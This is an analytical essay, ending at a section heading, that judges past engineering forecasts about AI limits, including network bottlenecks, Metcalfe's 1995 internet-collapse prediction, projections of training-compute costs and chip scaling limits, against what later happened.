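# How well have engineers' intuitions predicted AI progress?

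## What is an engineering intuition about AI, and how can its record be judged?

An engineering intuition about AI is a judgment based on experience with systems in another technical field. For example, a network engineer who knows nothing about AI might hear that a company will train one model on thousands of chips. The engineer would expect the chips to spend much of their time waiting for each other, because machines that share a job have to exchange results, and the exchange takes time. Engineers in hardware, computer systems, networking and security have made many such judgments publicly. They have said that computing power would run out, that chips had reached a ceiling, that AI would cost too much or fail too often to be useful, and that nobody could secure it.

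Training a model means using computers to adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. The work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. A cluster is a group of accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can work on one model. Quantities in this field grow so quickly that people often describe them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The chip industry has traditionally measured its progress against Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles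 about every two years. At that pace, growing by an order of magnitude takes a little under seven years.

### The waiting chips

The network engineer is right that accelerators have to wait for the network. In the simplest way of sharing the work, each accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of the data. They must all combine their computed corrections before starting the next step. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting traffic as N × b × 2(d − 1)/d, where N is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter and d the number of copies. With many copies, this approaches twice the size of the model. A model with ten billion two-byte parameters would then need about 40 gigabytes per step, which takes about three seconds at 100 gigabits a second and half a minute at 10.

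Engineers can hide or shrink this delay, but measurements from real clusters still show a lot of it. Li and colleagues examined a company's records of training five models on between 384 and 1,664 GPUs, and found that communication took up to 20, 27, 53, 43 and 55 per cent of the time. In *FCDP* (2026), training a ten-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs was 5.9 times slower over 10-gigabit Ethernet than over a specialised 100-gigabit network. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Swiss model Apertus on up to 4,096 GPUs, describes communication and the software around it as a bigger problem than the chips' peak arithmetic speed.

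Suppose that communication takes 55 per cent of each step and that none of it overlaps with arithmetic. Chips with infinitely fast arithmetic would then not even double the speed of training. The network is close to being a binding constraint, meaning the limit that holds a system back at a given time, so that relaxing any other limit would not help. (Faster chips would help a little here, so the term idealises slightly.)

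An engineer cannot predict from any of this how large a cluster people will build. In *Deploying AI at Meta Scale*, Alexis Bjorlin, Meta's vice-president for infrastructure engineering, headed one slide "Network is lagging on evolution curve" and sketched a training cluster for "2025+" with about 4,000 accelerators. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, in its report on the talk, *Meta Discusses AI Hardware and Co-packaged Optics*, agreed that chips' computing power was growing faster with each generation than their ability to move data on and off the chip. Yet Meta used 16,384 GPUs for the final stage of training Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, according to *RAPID-LLM* (2025). Bjorlin's slide was a sketch and set no upper limit, so this hardly counts as a failed forecast, but it does show that correctly diagnosing the network is little help in predicting the size of the next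 cluster.

### What engineers know at first hand

Hardware engineers know what a chip can do for a given area, power supply and price, and how long a new design takes to reach production. That does not tell them how many operations a given AI ability requires, which better algorithms can reduce even if chips do not improve. Systems engineers run the large jobs, so they see the costs and the machine failures, which *RAPID-LLM* describes as a constant reality at this scale. Their work does not tell them whether customers will tolerate the failures or pay the bill. Networking engineers understand delay and congestion, but not how much of the communication between chips a new training method could eliminate.

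Of the four groups, security engineers may have the knowledge that applies best to AI, since attackers keep doing what works. But their experience comes mostly from software that somebody wrote line by line, while a model learns its behaviour from data. Nobody in these four fields learns from their ordinary work how a model's abilities change as its training compute grows, or how much investors will spend to get round an obstacle.

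### When to trust an expert's intuition

In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, agreed on when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single good course of action and took it without comparing options. Kahneman had started out assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army, and had felt sure of his verdicts even though the statistics showed they were almost worthless. The two agreed that skilled intuition means recognizing something in a situation that matches a pattern in memory. It can develop only where the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted.

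Much of what engineers say about a running cluster meets both conditions. For the standard type of language model, Li and colleagues could calculate the traffic between every pair of chips before the job started, from the model's design and how engineers had divided it up. Training repeats the same pattern at every step, so an engineer who changes a setting soon sees the effect. An engineer who predicts that "this job will stall on that network" can draw on many earlier jobs.

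A judgment that AI progress will stop by a particular year has no comparable basis. Such a stop would happen at most once, forecasters would wait years to learn whether they were right, and the outcome depends on inventions and investment as much as on chips. Kahneman and Klein think nobody can become skilled at long-term political forecasting, because the environment offers no usable cues. Forecasting AI is probably less hopeless, since some of the relevant quantities have followed steady trends for years. But anyone can extend a trend, and surveys and forecasting tournaments are needed to test whether engineers predict better than that.

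Security falls in between. A tester who attacks a system learns quickly whether the attack worked, but a defender who has gone a year without a known breach may have built a good defence or may not have interested attackers.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for people who are skilled at some parts of their job but not others, such as auditors who are good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. They think this is normal among professionals. An engineer might correctly predict that a network will congest, then conclude that the models will therefore stop improving, which may be outside the engineer's expertise. Both predictions can feel equally certain to the engineer. Kahneman and Klein also remark that engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. If so, engineers who make public forecasts about AI are unusual in their profession.

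*Epistemic Trespassing*, by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019), describes experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Less obvious cases arise from what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. "Will a shortage of chips halt AI?" is one, because answering it requires facts about chip factories, machine learning and finance.

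Ballantyne argues that trespassers should lower their confidence unless they have a defence, and considers three: the other field has nothing relevant to offer, the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, or the trespasser's skills carry over. An engineer who can point to a physical limit will be drawn to the second defence. Even if the limit is conclusive about the hardware, it cannot settle what AI can achieve as long as researchers can reduce what they ask of the hardware.

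The claim that skills carry over is harder to dismiss. Ballantyne describes an experiment, first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, in which schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to adjust. The principle carried over because the new task had the same underlying structure. Ballantyne's other examples show that people often misjudge whether two tasks share a structure. In network engineering, the rule that a slow link holds up every machine waiting on it applies unchanged to AI clusters. Habits from ordinary data centres transfer less well, because training traffic is far more predictable and engineers can plan around it. Li and colleagues built a planning tool that uses this predictability and sped up training by up to 1.36 times compared with a widely used system.

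Some writers think this view of trespassing is too strict. The economics blogger Noah Smith objects in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne hardly considers the good that outsiders might do. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that they must also know how, and to whom, to defer. Ballantyne still leaves room for conditional claims, which suit engineers well. "If training goes on needing this much communication, very large clusters will waste most of their chips" is a claim about networks, but removing the condition would turn it into a prediction about machine learning research.

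### Three questions and a test case

Three questions separate what an engineer is well placed to judge from the rest of a forecast:

1. Was the constraint real?
2. Did it bind when the forecaster said it would?
3. Did it have the predicted consequence?

Bob Metcalfe invented Ethernet, the standard technology for wiring computers into a local network, and founded the networking company 3Com. In December 1995 he wrote in the trade weekly *InfoWorld* that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University's database of predictions. One reason he gave, also recorded there, was that the internet's protocols coped badly with overload and that flat-rate pricing could never pay for the new capacity that growth would require.

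The constraint Metcalfe described was real. For *End-to-End Internet Packet Dynamics*, Paxson sent test transfers between internet sites in December 1994 and again in November and December 1995, the same weeks in which Metcalfe was describing the network. At the 21 sites that took part both times, the share of packets lost rose from 2.7 to 5.2 per cent. About half of the connections lost none of the acknowledgements that receivers send back. On the others, the loss rate reached about 9 per cent in the later round, enough to slow a transfer badly.

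A shortage of equipment did more or less limit internet traffic in 1996. Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, gathered the recollections of network operators, who remembered traffic surging in 1995 and 1996 and then slowing sharply in 1997. In a number of cases it slowed because manufacturers did not yet have equipment with enough capacity. In the same exchange, John Lee passed on a former operations director's memory that switches at major exchange points were "regularly" bringing the internet down in late 1996, and that traffic jumped 70 per cent in the quarter after the manufacturer supplied six more. These memories were well over a decade old and are not entirely consistent, but they agree on a shortage of equipment at about the right time. Scott Bradner, who had argued with Metcalfe throughout 1996, thought the idea of a general collapse simplistic because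 the internet is a collection of separate providers. Even so, in *Was Bob a year too early?* (January 1997), he suspected that the crunch was coming.

The predicted consequence did not follow. Parts of the internet did fail, and The Independent reported in August 1996 that blackouts were becoming more common. But the best-known failures had other immediate causes. Netcom, an internet provider, lost service for 13 hours after an engineer typed an ampersand into a router by mistake. America Online went down during routine maintenance and cut off 6 million people for 19 hours, according to CBS News' *The day America Online went offline in 1996*, although one analyst quoted there blamed the company's rapid growth. Meanwhile the shortage gave manufacturers and telephone companies a reason to build, and Odlyzko dates a spurt in capacity to 1997 and 1998. Metcalfe had thought flat fees could not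 raise the money, but it came anyway, during what became the telecoms bubble. He was an insider in networking, but the part of his argument that failed most clearly was about finance.

### The hazards of keeping score

Metcalfe's forecast did not say how large an outage would count as a collapse, and he later gave two thresholds. In July 1996 Metcalfe (1996), in *InfoWorld Column on Netcom-Cisco Ampersand Collapse*, proposed to use the word whenever more than 50,000 people lost access for more than an hour. The Netcom failure, which took 400,000 customers offline for 13 hours, was about a hundred times that size in user-hours. By the following April, Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, was conceding defeat because 1996 had brought no "gigalapse", a single outage with a billion lost user-hours. The largest, at America Online, had reached 118 million. The second threshold is 20,000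 times the first. In 1996 one network operator put the number of people online at about 60 million, and at that figure a gigalapse would have required the entire internet to go down for almost 17 hours. The forecast is therefore true under the first definition and false under the second, and Metcalfe chose both afterwards. It seems fairest to go by what a reader would have understood at the time, and "catastrophically collapse" surely meant more than an outage at one provider.

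Metcalfe conceded that his prediction was wrong by liquefying the column in a blender and eating it in front of a conference audience. He guesses in The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015) that he is "better known for that mistaken prophecy than inventing Ethernet". Hardly anyone remembers an engineer who warned of a shortage, got the company to buy more switches and so made the warning look unnecessary. Any collection of well-known forecasts will therefore make engineers look worse than they are, and counting its hits and misses does not give an error rate.

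Timing also makes predictions hard to judge. Metcalfe named a year, but many claims about AI name none, or name one that is still in the future as of December 2026. For those claims, we can check whether the constraint exists, and sometimes whether it has begun to bind, but we can't yet say whether the predicted consequence will follow.

Judging a forecast also requires knowing who made it and for whom. Odlyzko recalls that network engineers in the 1990s found it easiest to get money for upgrades by citing the worst link at the busiest hour. Top managers came to believe that congestion was normal, when most data networks were largely idle, though Odlyzko wrote that "few people were lying." Engineers may likewise have their own budgets or products in mind when they warn about AI's limits or deny them. Some forecasters also work in AI themselves. Tim Dettmers, for instance, does research on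 both AI models and the hardware that runs them, so his forecasts are a weaker test of how much experience in another field helps in predicting AI progress.

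## Did AI run out of affordable computing power when forecasters said it would?

Between 2018 and 2023, several researchers argued that AI would soon need more computing power than anyone could afford. Few were practising hardware engineers, but they reasoned like engineers by counting operations, pricing them and comparing the total with a budget. They also gave growth rates and dates, which makes their forecasts much easier to score than Metcalfe's.

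### A trend that could not last

The argument started with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated how much compute was used to train well-known AI systems. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. Where a paper described its model fully enough, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and an assumed utilisation (the share of top speed that a real job achieves), usually 33 per cent. For AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

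Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind released in 2017. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold.

This growth came mostly from using more chips and partly from using better ones. AlexNet had trained on two graphics cards. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually end the trend, but thought it could last "several more years". The largest training runs still used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a congressional hearing to expect the trend to continue for five more years.

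In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long spending could sustain the growth in computing power used for the largest AI experiments. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation took between 4 and 12 years to fall tenfold, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at roughly $10 million. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A US government willing to spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, could sustain the trend for five or six years. Hardware a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years. Carey presented all of these estimates as upper bounds, since the trend might stop sooner for other reasons.

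Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Garfinkel expected that, barring major changes, progress would slow "pretty soon" and leave AI at a disappointing level. He pointed out that people treat it as bad news when other fields, such as drug discovery, need exponentially more money to keep up the same rate of progress.

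*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from 2019, replied that this argument assumes we know how capable AI already is. If capability is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, then learning that compute is higher than expected means the algorithms are worse than expected, but only if the estimate of capability was accurate. The objection is fair, though nobody at the time had a measure of capability good enough to settle it.

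### The price of halving the error

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) asked how much more computation is needed to improve a model. They examined 1,058 papers on five tasks: classifying images, detecting objects, answering questions, recognising names in text and translating.

They first derived a theoretical lower bound on the computation needed to improve performance. Deep learning works well when a model has more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow along with the number of examples, n. The computation needed for training depends on the parameters multiplied by the examples, so it grows at least as fast as n². In statistical theory, error falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. Computation therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance,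 and halving the error takes at least 16 times the computation.

Real models did much worse than that. On ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, Thompson and colleagues plotted error against computation on logarithmic scales and found a slope of −0.11. This means computation grew with roughly the ninth power of the improvement in error, so halving the error would take about 2⁹, or 512, times the computation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9, which puts the increase needed to halve the error between 128 times and about 15,000 times. Computation explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance. These figures are based on the computation in a single pass through the network, which few papers on the other four tasks reported in enough detail. More papers gave the hardware and time used for training, and with that measure the ImageNet exponent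 rose to about 14.

Later in the paper they projected the cost of better results. The best ImageNet system at the time had an error rate of 11.5 per cent and had cost about $1 million to train. Reaching 5 per cent would take about 100,000 times the computation and cost $100 billion, and reaching 1 per cent would cost $10²⁰. (The factor of 100,000 matches the exponent of 14. An exponent of 9 would give about 1,800.) An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well, but it put the cost of reaching even 5 per cent at $10¹⁹. The two estimates for 5 per cent differ by eight orders of magnitude, so they show little about the price except that it is too high.

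Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They concluded that progress on the benchmarks would stall unless researchers found far more efficient methods. On ImageNet, efficiency was already improving. The 11.5 per cent system trained on about 1,000 of Google's TPUs for six days. The best image classifier at the end of 2021 needed 512 TPUs for two days, about a sixth of the chip time, though perhaps on newer chips.

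### More than the whole US economy

The most detailed forecast came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, priced OpenAI's trend at what Google charged to rent its TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, or $1.65 million if the chips always ran at full speed. (Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million more realistic.) By the end of 2021 the trend implied a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days, costing more than $450 million. They then extended the line at constant prices:

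| What the money would otherwise buy | Cost | When one training run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the US produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

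Cheaper chips would barely change this. If the computation available per dollar doubled every four years, the projected cost would pass US GDP in November 2026. Doubling every two years would delay that only until May 2027. Computation that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year, and even the faster fall in prices would only reduce the growth in cost to about eightfold a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break "within two to three years at the latest", if it had not broken already.

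Their second argument concerned the supply of chips. They estimated from Nvidia's sales and market share that data centres received about 35 million accelerators a year. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. They acknowledged that the supply estimate was crude and probably too high, because it assumed that data-centre chips made up the same share of Nvidia's unit sales as of its revenue, even though they cost more than most of its chips. The projected growth in demand was so fast that even ten times as many chips would have postponed the date by only a year. They also warned that traffic between processors might be the main obstacle.

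Lohn and Musser expected growth in compute to slow rather than stop. They thought progress would then depend more on efficient algorithms, and that researchers would turn to models built for particular applications. Their example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only a few weeks to train on 16 TPUs. They also suggested that GPT-4 was taking so long because OpenAI had shifted to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes code.

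### The slowdown came, but not because the money ran out

These forecasters were right that the trend would break. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, reports in *Trends in AI* that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used five years earlier. At OpenAI's old rate, the increase would have been about 200,000-fold.

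Growth in computing power had already fallen behind the trend by the time GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 used less than twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had used in 2017, while the trend implied an increase of several hundredfold. AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, so this comparison exaggerates the slowdown, but Lohn and Musser's own trend line implied a model of 20,000 petaflop/s-days by then, more than five times what GPT-3 used. Much of the slowdown they predicted in January 2022 had therefore already happened, as they suspected. Brockman's forecast that the trend would last five more years was wrong almost from the start.

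It is less clear that cost caused the break. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars, and Google or Amazon could have paid a hundred times as much. In *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, Poleg reports that even in July 2026 the most expensive known training run had cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly what Lohn and Musser's trend line implied for the end of 2021. (The chart spreads the cost of the chips over their working life, so the developer's upfront bill would be larger.) Budgets were certainly limited, but that limit was not yet what held back growth. The growth up to 2018 was probably partly a one-off, because researchers who had been using a few graphics cards could move to hundreds of chips without spending much by a large company's standards.

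The slower trend still led to very large models. Carey had calculated that simulating a human brain for eighteen years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, using the median of the available estimates, and that the earlier trend would reach this by about the start of 2022. That is about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than Grok 4 used in 2025. The comparison with a brain is of doubtful value, but the dates show that the slowdown delayed training runs of that size by between three and four years.

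Progress did not slow in the way Garfinkel expected. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for models without this ability is 6 points a year. Compute was growing at less than half its old annual rate, but better ways of using it more than made up for the slowdown, at least on these tests.

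### Did developers turn to smaller, specialised models?

CSET continued to predict a turn away from scale. According to CSET, Musser argued at an event in May 2023 that growth in compute for the largest models was slowing and that most AI researchers were probably held back more by a lack of talent than by a lack of compute. That December, Lohn (2023) presented the evidence more fully in *Scaling AI*. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* concluded that "it seems that demand for the largest models is slowing."

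Lohn was right about the growth rate, since a bent line fitted the data for record-setting models far better than a straight one. The rest of his evidence was weaker. He noted that the gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and that OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5. One more doubling would have put GPT-5 in autumn 2028, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by May 2026.

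Lohn also used OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems to estimate how much performance would improve with more spending. A $10 million model would solve about 64 per cent of the problems at each attempt, a $100 million model 74 per cent, and a trillion-dollar model only about 91 per cent. Someone had already reached 94.4 per cent on the same benchmark by adapting GPT-4, which suggested that money was better spent on new methods than on scale. But gains on any test scored out of 100 shrink as models approach the top, even if customers would pay much more for the better model. Lohn acknowledged that small gains might unlock valuable abilities.

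The claim about demand rested largely on downloads from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. The two most popular language models there had only 110 million and 561 million parameters, and people downloaded each more than 40 million times a month. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, got 25 times as many downloads as the version with 65 billion. Lohn acknowledged that the data might be biased, since the most capable models were proprietary. Customers who pay for GPT-4 use it on OpenAI's servers without downloading it, so the figures left out most of the people who wanted the largest models.

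The market described in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows no sign of falling demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the price of renting a GPU rose about 30 per cent during the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. OpenAI also remained interested in scale despite the delay to GPT-4, which came out 14 months after Lohn and Musser's report and cost the company about $100 million.

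Some developers did limit the compute they used in individual training runs. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. But Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this would still be true if Anthropic's largest models had used more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that the big companies had put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods, and that evaluators did not find Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

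Lohn and Musser were therefore partly right about efficiency. They were wrong about specialisation, at least at the frontier, because these smaller models are still general-purpose. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so growth since then may well have been slower than fivefold a year.

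### Where the money came from

Investors in AI companies were paying for chips that would earn money for years, and one training run needed only some of them for part of that time. AI companies sell what they make, and they can use the same chips to train a model and then to serve customers. OpenAI noted in 2018 that companies already owned far more chips for inference than for training and could repurpose them. Carey, however, assumed that a company would pay for its largest experiment out of something like its existing research budget. Lohn and Musser compared the cost with a fusion laboratory, a particle search and the Moon landings, all of which governments paid for without expecting any revenue.

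Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 per cent of US GDP. Lohn and Musser had put the Apollo programme at 2.2 per cent of GDP and used it to show how absurd the trend would become. Carey's figure for NASA's peak was lower, at about 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's 2018 figure for the entire world's hardware budget was also $1 trillion. The industry did reach spending on the scale of Apollo, but it spread the money over many models and their users.

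Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, growing by about 70 per cent a year. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

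Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while the computation a chip delivers per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in compute. Cheaper computation also helped. At the prices Thompson and colleagues used, training Grok 4 would have cost about $5 billion.

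In their chip-supply argument, Lohn and Musser assumed that factory output was more or less fixed. A commenter on *On AI and Compute* had already argued in 2019 that manufacturers would build more factories if a new use for processors attracted enough money. This is close to what happened. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated the 2023 boom. Metcalfe had made a similar mistake about the internet when he assumed that flat fees could never pay for new capacity.

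### What could still slow the growth

Carey's basic argument still holds, because no cost can outgrow the economy forever. Epoch AI updated it in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was growing because its compute roughly quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled. If the two companies started with 20 per cent and both kept up that pace, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the world's total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, global capital spending would have to more than double every year, from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

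The length of training runs may become a limit sooner. Developers have been training for longer as well as on more chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects leading models to reach that point around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from 2025 to 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but they would then reach the limits on spending and supply sooner.

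*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will contain two million chips and cost $200 billion. Carey thought only the US government could spend that much on an experiment, although one supercomputer could run many experiments. If investors refuse to pay that much, growth in compute will slow again, but AI could keep improving. Epoch AI points out that companies would still add chips for years if spending stayed flat, and that they could keep researching and training new models with the chips they had.

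## Did chips stop improving?

Better chips have contributed much less than higher spending to the growth in training compute. Some hardware researchers think that even this contribution is nearly over, because chips are nearing physical limits on how fast and cheap they can get.

### Shrinking transistors

A transistor is an electrical switch. Turning it on or off takes energy proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what would happen if engineers made a transistor 30 per cent smaller in every direction and lowered its voltage by 30 per cent. Turning it on or off would take about a third of the energy (0.7³). It could also switch about 40 per cent faster, so it would use half the power. Engineers could therefore fit twice as many transistors in the same area and run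 them faster without producing more heat.

This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and designing them for lower voltages makes this leakage grow exponentially, so voltages almost stopped falling. Each new generation still gave engineers more transistors, but the chip would overheat if they ran them all faster. Clock speeds stayed at a few gigahertz, and engineers used the extra transistors to do many operations at the same time. GPUs work this way, which suits the arithmetic of AI.

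Experts had been too pessimistic about shrinking transistors and too optimistic about clock speeds. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that transistors would stop working properly below about a quarter of a micrometre. Manufacturers reached that size in the late 1990s and kept making transistors smaller. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that nobody had solutions to several problems with shrinking transistors further, but the industry found some. The 2001 edition of the industry's own roadmap projected clock speeds of more than 20 gigahertz by 2016, when ordinary processors actually ran at about 4. The projection extended a trend that depended on falling voltages.

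Transistors have kept shrinking, but more slowly. Cyfuture Cloud's *V100 vs H100 vs A100* lists 25.8 million transistors per square millimetre for Nvidia's V100 (2017), 65.6 million for the A100 (2020) and 98.3 million for the H100 (2022). Density grew fast enough to double every 2.2 years between the first two chips and every 3.4 years between the last two. All three chips are just over 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Nvidia got round this limit in its 2024 generation, Blackwell, by joining two pieces of silicon into one processor.

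*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 NVIDIA chips released between 2007 and 2025. The best chip's performance on 16-bit numbers rose 69 per cent a year, almost as fast as Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. But buyers had to accept higher prices and more heat, both of which they had mostly avoided under Dennard scaling. The best chip's power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

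### How much room physics leaves

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, can do 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. At 1,100 watts, each operation takes about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 27 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This overstates the gap somewhat, because one operation erases many bits. Even if it erased a hundred, the chip would still use about 270,000 times the minimum.

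Engineers can't get close to Landauer's limit with the present type of chip, because its wires and transistors need far more energy than that to work reliably. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips of this type could become about 200 times more efficient than the processors of the time, though that estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that energy efficiency on 32-bit numbers doubled every three years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about 23 years. Landauer's limit is therefore little help in predicting how much chips will improve this decade. Costs and manufacturing problems could stop progress much sooner.

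### Ten years of warnings from Tim Dettmers

Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running models with fewer bits per number, has predicted a hardware limit on AI several times since 2015. He says that Nvidia built all the findings of one of his papers into its Blackwell chips.

Dettmers's 2015 post compared computers with the brain and argued that the singularity, runaway growth in machine intelligence, was nowhere near. A reader objected in *comments on the singularity is nowhere near* that the analysis would be more reasonable as a forecast about copying a whole brain, since another algorithm might reach the same ability with much less computation.

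In a 2020 comment, Dettmers listed limits he expected chips to reach "within a couple of years". Engineers cannot build structures smaller than atoms, a surface can shed only so much heat, and printing errors become more likely as patterns shrink. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and larger on-chip memories are slower. He thought "two orders of magnitude of additional capability" were realistic, with perhaps one or two more from models that spread better over many chips. Beyond that, he wrote, models would not improve much.

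Dettmers did not say how he was measuring capability. If he meant training compute, his allowances add up to three or four orders of magnitude. Grok 4 used just over three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, so by that measure his ceiling has held so far. He was wrong about how soon it would matter, because models improved greatly after 2022. In January 2026 he advised readers to have AI agents write more than 90 per cent of their code and text.

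Dettmers also predicted in the 2020 comment that three-dimensional memory would probably remain almost uneconomic because manufacturing it was so unreliable. Yet every leading AI chip now uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another. Nvidia's best chip had 80 gigabytes of it in 2020 and 270 in 2025. Dettmers was right that such memory is hard to make, but buyers wanted it enough to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that HBM and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

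### The cost of moving data

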